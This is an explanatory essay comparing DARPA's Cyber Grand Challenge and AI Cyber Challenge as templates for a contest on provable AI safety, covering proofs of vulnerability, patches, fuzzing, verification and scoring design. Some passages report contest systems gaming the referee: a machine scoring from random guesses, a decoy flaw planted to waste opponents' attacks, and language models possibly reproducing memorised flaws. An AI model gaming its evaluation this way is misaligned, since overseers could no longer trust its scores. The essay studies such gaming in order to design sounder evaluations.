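# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as models for a competition in provable AI safety

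## The two competitions and the ideas needed to follow them

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were prize contests in which computer programs searched other programs for security flaws and repaired them, with no human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot technology for the US military, ran the first from 2013 to 2016 and the second from 2023 to 2025. Both began with the goal of software that attackers cannot break into. That goal was too vague to score, so DARPA narrowed it to tasks that one machine could attempt and another could score.

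Some AI researchers now want safety guarantees for AI systems that are as strong as mathematical proofs. That goal is at least as vague as the goal of secure software was in 2013. Whether a contest could advance it as DARPA's two contests advanced software repair depends largely on the difference between showing that a program has a flaw and showing that it has none.

### The two contests

DARPA announced the CGC in October 2013. At the time, skilled analysts searched for software flaws largely by hand, often spending weeks or months on one problem, and DARPA wanted machines that could do the work in seconds. DARPA (2013) named its earlier races for driverless vehicles as the model. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, no vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, so the $1 million prize went unclaimed, but in 2005 five finished and Stanford's won $2 million.

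The Cyber Grand Challenge had 104 registered teams, of which 28 got through two dry runs to the qualifying event in June 2015 (DARPA, 2015). Each team's machine then had 24 hours to analyse and secure 131 programs. DARPA funded seven teams, and most of the others funded themselves. Three DARPA-funded teams and four from the open track reached the final, and each was to receive $750,000 to prepare for it.

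The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 as a game of Capture the Flag, in which each team defends its own copy of some software while trying to break into the other teams' copies. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second and won $1 million. Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, won $750,000 for third place, which DARPA did not confirm until 7 August (DARPA 2016).

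Seven years later, on 9 August 2023, DARPA announced AIxCC. Teams could now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which CGC teams had not had. DARPA ran the competition with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency for medical research. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) put the prize money at $29.5 million. Up to seven small businesses would get $1 million each before the main contest, up to seven semifinal winners would get $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final would share $8.5 million.

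In *SoK*, a study of the whole AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 42 teams at the August 2024 semifinal, while DARPA (2024) spoke of nearly 40 systems. Seven teams went on to the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on projects written in C and Java. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final and $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (8 August 2025). Trail of Bits, a small New York company, won $3 million, and Theori, a US and Korean team, won $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the finalists credits to use their language models, and Microsoft supplied cloud credits for the semifinal and expert advice throughout.

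Both contests barred people from helping the machines during play. DARPA calls such a machine a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, demonstrates and repairs software flaws by itself. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), a team faced disqualification if it helped its CRS during an event, whether by taking a program apart or by writing a fix. DARPA kept its inspection methods secret so that teams could not plan around them. AIxCC enforced its ban more simply. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), every team lost access to its own cloud account when a round opened, and the scored round was due to open on 26 June 2025. The rules allowed teams to build, tune and debug their systems beforehand, and they had done so for months. They could not rescue a system that got stuck during a round, so the score measured the software as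 they had left it.

### A small program with a flaw in it

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* contains a function small enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary. It takes a list `s` and a value `x`, and returns the item that stands just before `x`. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
before(s, x):
    if x is not in s: return nothing
    i = position of the first x in s
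    return s[i - 1]
```

Positions start at 0. Given the list [7, 3, 9] and the value 9, the function finds 9 at position 2 and returns the item at position 1, which is 3. Given the same list and the value 7, it finds 7 at position 0 and tries to return the item at position −1, which doesn't exist. In C, a program that does this may crash or read whatever is in memory just before the list. A stranger on the internet who can choose `x` and see the answer may learn something private.

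That makes the mistake a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that an attacker can trigger to cause harm. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption software of many websites, was a similar mistake. It let an attacker make a server read past the end of a block of memory and send back the data stored there. According to figures DARPA gave after the CGC final, Heartbleed went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure servers open to theft.

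The list [7, 3, 9] together with the value 7 is a *proof of vulnerability* (PoV), an input or interaction that triggers a flaw. Despite its name, a PoV is a demonstration, not a mathematical proof.

A *patch* is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability and, in DARPA's definition for AIxCC, preserves what the software is meant to do. The essay's patch adds a case that returns the last item when `x` is at position 0, as if the list were a circle. The second requirement matters because the first is always easy to meet on its own. A function that returned nothing for every input would never read outside the list, but it would be useless. Both contests therefore ran functionality tests, which automatically checked that a repaired program still did its job. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, referees in the CGC final sent thousands of legitimate requests to each program and recorded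 which ones it handled correctly.

*Fuzzing* finds the flaw by trial and error. A fuzzer starts from an ordinary input, such as the list [7, 3, 9] and the value 9, and rapidly makes random changes to it, running the program on each variant and keeping those that reach new code or cause a crash. Before long, some variant has `x` equal to the first item. The fuzzer needs a *harness*, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw data into a list and a value and passes them to the function. It also needs a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that makes the program stop and report when it commits a given kind of error. Without the sanitizer, a read from position −1 might return a meaningless number, and the fuzzer would miss the error.

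Fuzzing works poorly when only a very specific input triggers the bug. Suppose the function ran only on requests that opened with one specific 32-bit number. Random guessing would hit that number about once in 4.3 billion tries. *Symbolic execution* works much better in this case because it runs the program on unknowns instead of values. As the tool follows a path through the code, it records the conditions an input must meet to take that path: the request opens with the right number, `x` occurs in `s`, and its first position is `i`. It then adds the condition that `i − 1` is below zero and passes all the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver might return the list [5] and the value 5, which is a working PoV.

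Symbolic execution can produce too many paths to explore. The search for `x` moves along the list one item at a time, so a list of *n* items gives *n* + 1 paths, one for each place `x` could first turn up and one for the case where it never does. Real programs nest such loops inside one another, which increases the number of paths so quickly that the tool usually has to stop at some limit. DARPA expected CGC teams to improve and combine existing techniques, including fuzzing and symbolic execution.

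Both look for a bad input. *Formal verification* is the attempt to prove that there are none, and it requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the patched function, the specification could be that it never reads outside the list and that it returns nothing if `x` is not in the list, the last item if the first `x` is at the front, and the item just before the first `x` otherwise.

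The proof that the final step never reads outside the list has three cases. If `x` is absent, the function returns before it gets there. If `x` stands at position 0, the list has at least one item, so it has a last item to read. If `x` stands at some later position `i`, then `i − 1` is at least 0 and smaller than the length of the list. There are no other cases, so the property holds for every list of every length. (The argument takes for granted that the search for `x` reports a true position, and that needs a proof of its own.)

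Specifications can also have bugs, as the essay accidentally shows. Its specification of the patched function required `x` to be the first item whenever the result equals the last item. For the list [a, r, x, r], the function correctly returns r, the item before `x`. The last item is also r, but `x` is not first, so a correct answer breaks the specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, rejected the code. It also warned that the list might be empty at a point where `x` had already been found in it, and a programmer has to add hints to remove that warning. The essay concludes that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which is less than most people mean by correctness.

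A *proof checker* is a small trusted program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take years of work or a great deal of computing, but checking one is mechanical, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. This suits a contest well, because the organiser can trust the verdict without knowing the entrant's method, provided the statement proved is the one that mattered.

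### One input or every input

A program has a flaw if it misbehaves on at least one input, so a single PoV proves that the flaw exists. Proving that the program has no such flaw requires ruling out the misbehavior on every input, which tests of only some inputs cannot do. The unpatched function, for example, would pass a thousand tests if none of them asked for the first item.

Dijkstra (1970) made the best-known statement of this in *Notes on Structured Programming*, writing that tests can reveal bugs but cannot establish that a program is free of them. His example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Today, a processor that tested a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months. But for two 64-bit numbers,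 now an ordinary size, the same processor would need around 10^22 years to test just the multiplier.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure, as the three-case proof does, instead of treating it as a black box. The slogan has exceptions. If a function accepts only a few thousand inputs, testing them all proves it correct. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the function is right for a whole class whenever it is right for one member, and then test one member of each. This second method still requires reasoning about the code, because tests alone can't show that a result for one member holds for its whole class.

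The referee scores a claim that a flaw exists by running the PoV and observing the result. A patch is harder to score, because the claim that it works covers every input and the referee can run only a finite set of tests. A *plausible patch* is one that passes every automated test, while a *correct patch* removes the flaw and leaves the intended behaviour unchanged. No finite set of tests can reliably distinguish the two in a program of realistic size. Neither contest awarded points for proving that a program has no flaws. A CRS that searched a program and found nothing had shown very little, since it might have missed a flaw.

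In the strict sense, a *safety guarantee* for an AI system is a proved statement that the system meets a specification under stated assumptions, either without exception or with a stated probability. For a neural network that steers a small drone, the statement might be that in any wind below ten metres per second the drone never comes within two metres of a person, or that the chance of its doing so in an hour's flight is below one in a million. The proof would concern a mathematical model of the drone, the wind and the people, and it would not cover stronger winds. This is why the research agenda known as guaranteed safe AI requires an explicit model of the world alongside the specification and the proof. A high score on a safety test is not a guarantee in this sense, however long the test, because a guarantee is a claim about all inputs. Nor is it a guarantee if a team of experts tries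 to make the system misbehave and fails. The drone's specification is easier to write than a chatbot's because it uses measurable distances. If a chatbot must never help anyone do serious harm, the hard part is defining "help" and "serious harm" precisely enough for a proof to be about them.

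## Deciding what counts as evidence

DARPA's contests moved too fast for a security expert to read each report of a flaw and decide whether to believe it. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's programs and results, the CGC final used 82 programs over 96 rounds. Each round had 270 seconds of play and at least 30 seconds for scoring. The organisers therefore had to decide in advance what a machine would submit and what the referee would run on it.

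### The four aims of the CGC's scoring designers

In *House Rules*, an article written after the final, the designers say they wanted a score that was fair between methods, resisted collusion, reflected the real world and needed no human judgement (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018).

For fairness, the score could not depend on how a CRS found or repaired a flaw. The designers could penalise a repaired program for using too much memory, because memory use is a property of the program itself, but they could not give a bonus for symbolic execution or require a CRS to follow a particular procedure.

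The organisers worried about collusion because the qualifying event was online and open to many teams. One group could register fake teams to submit attacks that its real team already knew how to block. The organisers therefore could not trust competitors' attacks as much as their own *reference PoVs*, which included at least one attack for each flaw they had planted.

To be relevant to real-world use, the scoring had to measure more than security. A repaired program had to keep working, and it had to stay about as fast and small as before, because many security products that slowed systems down have failed to catch on.

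Automated evaluation excluded expert opinion from the scoring. It was probably the most restrictive of the four aims, because it ruled out everything that only a person can judge, such as how clearly a competitor explains why a flaw is dangerous. It also made security a relative measure, since no known analysis can list every exploitable flaw in a program, as Price and colleagues point out. The referee could measure only how well a program withstood the attacks someone had supplied.

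### From a crash to a stolen secret

In the CGC's qualifying event, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) was a script of messages that crashed the program. The crash counted only if the operating system stopped the program for accessing memory it wasn't allowed to use or for trying to run an invalid instruction. Operating systems already detect these errors, so the referee had nothing to interpret. But a crash is weak evidence that a flaw is dangerous, because some flaws can only stop a program, and an attacker who wants passwords gains little by shutting the server down.

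For the final, DARPA required evidence of a specific harm and accepted two types. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* (CFE is the CGC Final Event) explains how they worked. A Type 1 proof of vulnerability (PoV) showed that an attacker could take control of the program. A processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register, or small store, called the instruction pointer, and whoever can set that address can decide what the program does next. The PoV was a small program that sent the referee a list of the bits it could control: at least 20 of the 32 in the instruction pointer, and at least 20 in one other register. The referee sent back values for those bits, and the PoV had to crash the target with exactly those values in place. A random crash would match 40 bits about once in a trillion tries. Type 1 represented remote code execution, in which an attacker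 runs their own instructions on someone else's computer.

A Type 2 PoV represented the theft of secrets and did not require a crash. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the instructions for the people who wrote the contest's programs, describes a page of 4,096 random bytes at a fixed address in every program. The bytes changed with every connection, and a PoV succeeded if it reported any four consecutive bytes from the page.

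Four bytes were slightly too few to rule out lucky guesses. The page holds 4,093 overlapping groups of four, so a blind guess is right about once in a million tries. Price and colleagues report that one team's machine sent random guesses when it had no real attack, and that one of those guesses was correct. Each machine could attack every opposing copy of a program ten times a round, and every program stayed in play for at least 15 rounds. A machine that only guessed would have had at least 73,800 tries and about a 7% chance of at least one correct guess. Requiring eight bytes would have cut the chance per guess to about one in 4.5 quadrillion, with almost no extra work for an honest entrant.

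The two types specified the harm an attack had to cause but allowed any method of causing it. In round 18, team Disekt's machine scored a Type 2 success against another team, CSDS. Lunge Technology's trace of the attack shows that the machine took over the program's execution and ran its own code to read the secret page. The referee needed only the bytes from that page to confirm the success.

A demonstration also has to work on the referee's machine. One team added a fake flaw to its repaired programs. The flaw looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. To make results repeatable, the organisers drew all the randomness available to programs and PoVs from a generator with a known seed.

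### Tests as a specification

To check that a repaired program still worked, the referee needed a statement of what the program was supposed to do. DARPA got one by requiring each program's author to write a test generator, which produced both the requests and the rules for judging the replies. Price and colleagues describe the result as effectively a specification that a machine can check. A generator could produce thousands of cases, and for the final, DARPA required each generator to be able to produce at least a million different ones.

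DARPA's *Understanding Poll Generators* builds a test generator for a toy service that tells users whether a word is a palindrome. The paper draws the possible conversation as a graph, from the greeting to the request for a word, then to the answer and back to the next request. Each test is a random walk through this graph. At a fifth of the requests, the generator sends a palindrome, made by writing up to 16 random characters and then the same characters backwards, and checks that the service says yes. At the others, it sends a random string that is not a palindrome and checks that the service says no.

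The generator makes each palindrome by writing a word forwards and then backwards, so the result always has an even number of letters. It never sends "level" or "racecar", and a repaired service that wrongly rejected both would pass a million tests out of a million. This example comes from a tutorial, but real test suites have similar gaps. DARPA warned its authors that code no test exercised might count as superfluous, so for scoring purposes a program's intended behaviour was whatever its tests covered.

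DARPA guarded against some bad specifications. Authors could not produce the expected answers by running the program itself, because any bug in it would then have become part of the specification. They also had to supply a patched version of each program. DARPA then checked that the reference PoV worked on the flawed version and failed on the patched one, and that both versions passed the functionality tests. The organisers of any contest can likewise use a version known to be bad and another known to be good to test the referee before entrants arrive.

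Wiping the secret page would have been an easy defence against Type 2 attacks, so in its instructions DARPA also urged authors to make the page part of the program's normal work, for example as the map of a maze or a list of login details. A program without the page would then fail its tests.

### AIxCC's four tasks

AIxCC used existing open-source projects, and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in those. DARPA therefore defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets some input cause a crash through one of the harnesses supplied with the project. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws of 34 different kinds in the final. Flaws that were already in the code also scored if a CRS could produce the crash.

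The first task was to find a flaw and submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which consisted of the input bytes, the harness name and the build settings, including any sanitizer. The referee built the project with the same settings and ran the input. The crash had to recur reliably, and the fault had to be in the project, not the harness.

DARPA's original plan was stricter. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) describes a draft in which each PoV came with a "proof of understanding" that named the sanitizer it would trigger. In the final, more kinds of flaw counted because DARPA scored crashes that no sanitizer had caused. lkmidas (2025), a finalist, lists timeouts and running out of memory among them. For example, DARPA's Java challenge *Arch Assembly Full* includes a flaw that makes a program read endlessly when it opens a certain kind of mail attachment, and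 the evidence for it is that the program never finishes. The same challenge has a "zip slip", which lets a malicious archive write files outside the folder the user chose. A zip slip need not crash the program, so a sanitizer has to detect it and stop the program.

The second task was to write a patch, submitted as a list of changes to the C or Java source. The referee applied it, rebuilt the project, ran the functionality tests and replayed the known PoVs for the flaw.

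The third task was to judge bug reports from other sources. Static analysers, which look for flaws by reading code without running it, raise many false alarms and often write their reports in a standard format called SARIF. DARPA sent each CRS 13 such reports during the final, eight valid and five invalid. The CRS could answer "correct" or "incorrect" with a written reason, and the rules required only that the reason not be blank. A CRS that answered "correct" every time would have been right about eight of the 13 without reading any code.

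The fourth task was to bundle findings about the same flaw, such as a PoV and the patch that fixed it. The referee could check this link by running the patched program on the PoV. To link a PoV to a bug report, the referee checked whether it triggered the same flaw as a PoV the organisers had kept back. A bundle therefore gave some evidence that a CRS understood what it had found, and the referee could check it without reading an explanation.

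DARPA allowed for human review of AIxCC submissions after the round, although the CGC's designers had ruled out human review as a basis for scoring.

### Heartbleed under both sets of rules

Cromulence's *CROMU_00097*, a challenge in the CGC final, recreated Heartbleed inside an invented message-board service. A user could send the server a "heartbeat" message containing some data and a number giving the data's length. The server sent back that many bytes without checking the number, so an overstated length made it read past the data into whatever came next in memory. Secret bytes reached that part of memory only after a connection's opening messages, so a PoV had to get through those messages, place the heartbeat just before the secret, and then overstate the length.

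The AIxCC final had no planted flaw in OpenSSL, the software that contained the original Heartbleed. The last four rows of the table show how the final's rules would have applied if it had.

| Task | What the machine submits | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| CGC: attack | A program that opens a connection, sends the false length and reports four leaked bytes | Runs it against an opponent's server and compares the bytes with the secret page |
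| CGC: repair | A replacement for the compiled program | Runs functionality tests and opponents' attacks |
| AIxCC: PoV | The bytes of the bad messages, with the harness and sanitizer named | Builds OpenSSL with that sanitizer, runs the bytes and looks for a crash |
| AIxCC: patch | A few lines of C that compare the stated length with the real one | Rebuilds, runs the tests and replays all known PoVs for the flaw |
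| AIxCC: report | "Correct", with a reason, for a report of an over-read at that line | Compares the verdict with the known answer |
| AIxCC: bundle | A claim that the PoV, patch and report belong together | Runs the patch against the PoV, and matches the PoV and patch to the flaw in the report |

AIxCC's PoV is much easier to produce, because the sanitizer stops the program at the first byte read out of bounds and nothing secret has to leak. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, rediscovered the original flaw with an ordinary fuzzer and a sanitizer, without specific knowledge of the bug. In the CGC final, three machines each attacked all six opponents in the first round of this challenge, and all 18 attacks failed. ForAllSecure's Mayhem first succeeded in round 3, against Disekt. According to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, six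 of the seven teams patched the flaw but only one had a PoV.

The pattern was reversed in one AIxCC challenge, DARPA's *beard variant*, a planted overflow in code that formats numbers. Six teams earned points for PoVs, but only two earned points for patches. Two flaws are too few to prove anything, and these two differed in more than the rules they were scored under, but the results are what one would expect if stealing a secret is harder than causing a crash.

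Heartbleed also shows why Zhang and colleagues call the judging of bug reports semi-subjective. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler puts the original bug in standard weakness category 126, buffer over-reads. Cromulence put its close copy in category 788, access to memory after the end of a buffer. Both labels are reasonable, but AIxCC's rules required a CRS to consider every field of a report, and a strict reader could mark one of these labels wrong. This kind of dispute cannot arise when the evidence is four leaked bytes.

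### What this evidence cannot express

Every program in the CGC final contained at least one planted flaw, with a reference proof of vulnerability (PoV) to demonstrate it. Price and colleagues report that the competitors proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. The other 62 were also flawed, so the lack of a successful attack did not show that a program was safe.

AIxCC came closest to scoring a claim that a flaw was absent when a cyber reasoning system marked a bug report "incorrect", which meant that the code did not have the reported flaw at the reported location. But the system offered no proof, and the referee could score the answer only because the organisers already knew whether the report was correct. The same method cannot score such claims about software whose flaws are unknown.

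Errors that cause neither a crash nor a leak, such as wrong answers from a palindrome service, also go undetected unless a functionality test happens to cover them. In AIxCC, the flaw also had to be reachable through a harness. Zhang and colleagues list five projects in the final that had no harness, and DARPA did not score them.

Design flaws are even harder to capture. The Heartbleed challenge, for example, encrypted messages with a simple scheme based on XOR, an operation that combines a message with a key bit by bit and undoes itself when repeated. Such schemes are usually easy to break for someone who records enough traffic. A real security review would probably have ranked this among the most serious problems, but a CRS that noticed it would have had nothing to submit, because reading other people's messages neither crashes the server nor takes bytes from its secret page.

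### A test for a proposed artefact

The designer of a new contest can ask whether each submission is small, hard to fake, tied to the real goal and checkable with little computing. Size and computing needs are easy to measure in a trial run. In each round, the CGC's referee could run up to 1,050 functionality tests on each program, alongside the attacks. For an AI contest, the trial should include the largest model the organisers expect to run, since running it may take far more computing than running a small server program.

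The designer can often calculate how easy an artefact is to fake, and should do so by multiplying an unskilled entrant's chance of succeeding on each try by the number of tries the rules allow. A Type 2 PoV had a one-in-a-million chance of being faked by luck, which looked safe until a machine had tens of thousands of tries. A verdict on a bug report is too easy to get right by luck unless the contest has many more reports or requires evidence with each verdict.

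There is no way to calculate whether the artefact is tied to the goal, but it helps to look for entries that would score without serving the goal, and for good work that would score nothing. A crash from lack of memory may score without serving the goal, while the discovery of a weak cipher is good work that would go unscored. For the drone that must stay two metres from people, an entrant could submit a pattern of wind, within the agreed limit, that drives it too close in a simulator. The pattern is small, easy to replay and hard to fake, but its relevance depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the goal is a guarantee that no such wind exists, even a perfect simulator can't provide it, and the entrant has to submit a proof.

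## Choosing between a simplified environment and real code

For the CGC, DARPA built an operating system that nobody else used and had authors write every program from scratch. For AIxCC, it planted flaws in open-source software that people already relied on. The CGC's custom environment made results easier to measure than real code did, but harder to apply elsewhere.

### An operating system with seven system calls

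The CGC's operating system was DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, a stripped-down relative of Linux. Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has more than 300 system calls. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), Shellphish's account of its CGC machine, lists seven for DECREE: end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random bytes. A DECREE program could not open files or start threads, which let parts of a program run at the same time.

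DECREE's short list of system calls mattered most for symbolic execution, which almost every CGC team used. A symbolic execution tool can't pass unknown values to a real operating system, so its developers have to model what each system call does to the program's memory. The model for DECREE's `receive` only has to put some number of unknown bytes at a given address. The Linux call `mmap` can make a whole file appear in memory, so its model also has to track which file is open and what it contains. Shellphish's members regarded this work as tedious engineering, and with DECREE they had to do almost none of it.

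Runs were also reproducible. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016), written by the organisers of a hacking contest for people, compares a DECREE program to a mathematical function. Given the same starting conditions and inputs, the program should execute the same instructions, access the same memory and produce the same output every time. A crash a machine found in its own tests would therefore recur when the referee ran the input. This reproducibility required the ban on files, since a file can change between runs.

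Entering took little work by the standards of the field. Shellphish built its first CRS in the two and a half weeks before the qualifying event and still reached the final. A dozen people then built the final machine in just over three months, about three person-years of work by the team's estimate.

DARPA also wanted to stop teams from preparing for particular programs, so the programs used no existing network protocol. DARPA (2014) explained that a machine would then have to work out everything it knew about a program during the event, and summed up the approach on a slide as "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". The isolation also made the competition safer, because an attack on a DECREE program could not be used against real computers.

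Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) argued for testing tools on purpose-written programs. With a real application, nobody can say what share of the bugs a tool has missed. The CGC's programs had known flaws, so the misses could be counted, yet they were varied and included games, content management systems and image processors. DARPA could also aim for a level of difficulty, and its instructions to the programs' writers warned against making them so hard that no competitor would make progress or so easy that they would measure nothing. The finalists still proved only about a quarter of the final's programs vulnerable, so writing programs to order did not guarantee the right difficulty.

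The custom platform also created extra work. Some of DARPA's tools needed a modified kernel and ran only inside a 32-bit virtual machine, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that fitting them into their team's cluster took several weeks. DARPA's compiler also inserted the same PDF file into every program, along with code that read through it at startup. A machine could improve its performance score by removing the file, but this technique had few uses outside the CGC.

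### What it took to leave DECREE

Trail of Bits's CRS, Cyberdyne, searched for flaws on behalf of one of the CGC finalists. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how the company later used it to audit Linux software. Its engineers could reuse most of Cyberdyne only because they converted the Linux programs to run on DECREE instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux.

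To do this, they first wrote a standard C library that used only DECREE's seven calls. When a program requested a file, a thread or a new process, the library usually reported a fake success or an error. A few requests needed more careful imitation. For example, the library had to return a plausible date when a program requested the time, and the clock could not run backwards. The engineers then rebuilt each program and its dependencies with a customised compiler. Build systems differed so much that most projects still needed manual work.

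For libraries, the engineers also had to write harnesses, which they called drivers, by hand. They could not port programs that depended on graphics or shared memory, or software without available source code.

In August 2016 Cyberdyne audited zlib, a widely used compression library, for a fund run by Mozilla. It found no memory errors, as the engineers had expected, because people had already examined the code closely. The audit ran 98.3% of the lines in one of the files where earlier flaws had occurred, but none of the lines in another file, `infback.c`, because no driver called it. The clean result is therefore some evidence about the first file only.

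Mayhem had already been used on real software before its developers extended it for the CGC. As a research project at Carnegie Mellon, it had reported 1,200 crashes in programs from Debian, a version of Linux. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how, after the contest, an engineer ran Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool for inspecting compiled programs. Mayhem found more than ten bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation, in code that other people had already fuzzed heavily. The company doesn't say there how much of Mayhem it had to change, so the result shows that the technology worked on real software, but not how much work it took to adapt.

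In *QSYM*, Yun, Lee and colleagues measured the gap between CGC programs and real code for hybrid tools, which combine fuzzing with symbolic execution. In six of 126 CGC programs, Shellphish's hybrid tool, Driller, had found crashes that neither technique could find alone. But on ordinary Linux programs, its symbolic engine, angr, took nearly eight minutes to do a calculation that a processor finished directly in about a thousandth of a second. Angr also had models for only 22 of the 337 system calls in the version of Linux they examined. Its model of `mmap` supplied empty memory instead of the file's contents, and Driller could not generate any tests for the image library libtiff.

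One design choice had an advantage on DECREE that did not carry over to Linux. Driller saved snapshots of a program partway through a run so that it could try both sides of a branch without starting again. On the CGC programs, snapshots improved its code coverage in 76 cases and reduced it in 17. On Linux, the kernel holds part of a program's state, such as its open files, so a snapshot of the program alone misses that part. QSYM dropped snapshots, reran the program each time and let the real operating system handle the system calls. It found 13 new bugs in eight real programs that OSS-Fuzz or other leading fuzzers had already tested.

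QSYM also covered more code than Driller in 104 of the 126 CGC programs, so the simplified programs would have ranked these two tools correctly. But they gave no one a reason to solve the problem of the missing system calls.

### Real projects with new flaws in them

For the AIxCC semifinal, the organisers adapted each project separately, which took a lot of engineering. They based the final on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and holds build instructions and harnesses for each one. The number of projects rose from five to 28, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

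Zhang and colleagues count 24 projects with harnesses. The smallest was libexif, a library of about 16,000 lines that reads the data cameras attach to photographs. The largest was Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. Of the 63 planted flaws, 40 were in C code and 23 in Java. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, the CRS had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had to examine a recent set of changes, as a developer reviewing new code would.

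Language models are trained on the public history of real projects. For its first sample challenge, DARPA put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits objected that the training data of commercial models almost certainly included such flaws and blog posts explaining them, so a CRS could score by reproducing a memorised answer. For the final, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past flaws without copying them. A few others were genuine flaws that the organisers had come across while preparing the contest or that OSS-Fuzz had found but not yet reported.

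This removes the simplest form of cheating by memory, but it cannot remove a model's general familiarity with a well-known project. Trail of Bits had also asked DARPA to keep at least 65% of the projects secret until each stage. Five of the seven finalists arrived with test inputs they had collected from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. This was hardly unfair, since a sensible maintainer would do the same, but the CGC's invented protocols had made it impossible.

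Some of the planted flaws were also less realistic than the code around them. At least three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", in the style of hacking contests, and deleting the labelled code was enough to fix them.

### Builds, sanitizers and other obstacles

Zhang and colleagues tested which planted flaws an ordinary parallel fuzzer could find under laboratory conditions, then examined those the finalists had missed. The finalists had usually missed a flaw because their CRS did not account for some awkward feature of the project.

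| Project | What was awkward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | 47 harnesses of about 455 MB each | Machines ran out of disk space or memory |
| libavif (images) | Its own way of starting the fuzzer | Systems failed to set themselves up |
| PDFBox (PDF files) | A build that downloaded its own fuzzing tool | The build bypassed the tools the CRS had installed |
| dav1d (video) | A flaw that only a less common sanitizer detects | Only Trail of Bits' system handled it |
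| systemd (Linux services) | A flaw that crashed on the second run, not the first | Systems that ran each input once threw away valid PoVs |

DECREE's design prevented problems like the systemd case. The AIxCC referee ran each input 100 times by default, so it would have accepted PoVs that some systems had already discarded. In another case, Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of the team's repair tools in the laboratory, it was able to fix the Wireshark flaw.

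Whether such failures spoil the measurement depends on the aim. DARPA wanted systems that developers could use, and a tool that can't build Wireshark is no use to Wireshark's developers. But someone who wants to know which method reasons best about code would learn little from a system failing because its disk was full. Zhang and colleagues usually could not tell why a system had missed a particular flaw, partly because teams uploaded only some of their logs.

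### The flaws nobody planted

If a contest's programs resemble real software, they should contain flaws that the organisers did not put there. The CGC's programs did surprisingly well on this test. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Stortz (2017) quotes figures from Chris Eagle showing that at least five of the 20 programs that machines proved vulnerable in the final contained unintended flaws. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive also records that the machines found and fixed such flaws. Shortly before the final, Trail of Bits had said it was very confident that people had found every bug in the CGC programs released by then.

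So an unplanted flaw shows only that a program is complicated enough for its author to make mistakes. A better test of realism is whether anyone outside the contest has a reason to fix the flaw. Many people depend on the programs used in AIxCC, whereas nobody depended on the CGC's. At the AIxCC semifinal, the systems found one real bug, in the database software SQLite3, which DARPA reported to the project (DARPA, 2024). They found many more at the final, for which there are three published counts.

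DARPA announced 18 flaws on 8 August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. According to its presentation, all 11 patches were for Java flaws, and the systems wrote three of them without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' full database, list 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, and report that the systems patched 12 of the 25. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), gives 27. OSTIF, which arranges security reviews, hired Ada Logics to check the findings before anyone contacted the maintainers, and the firm's engineers reproduced all 27.

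The three figures probably differ because they count different things at different times. DARPA released its first tally while disclosure was still under way. The figure of 25 comes from a later analysis that grouped crashes into distinct flaws. Woeste's 27 are "candidate" issues, and analysts may disagree about whether two reports describe the same flaw. DARPA and Woeste give totals without listing each finding, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. For most purposes, "about 25 reproducible bugs" is a fair summary.

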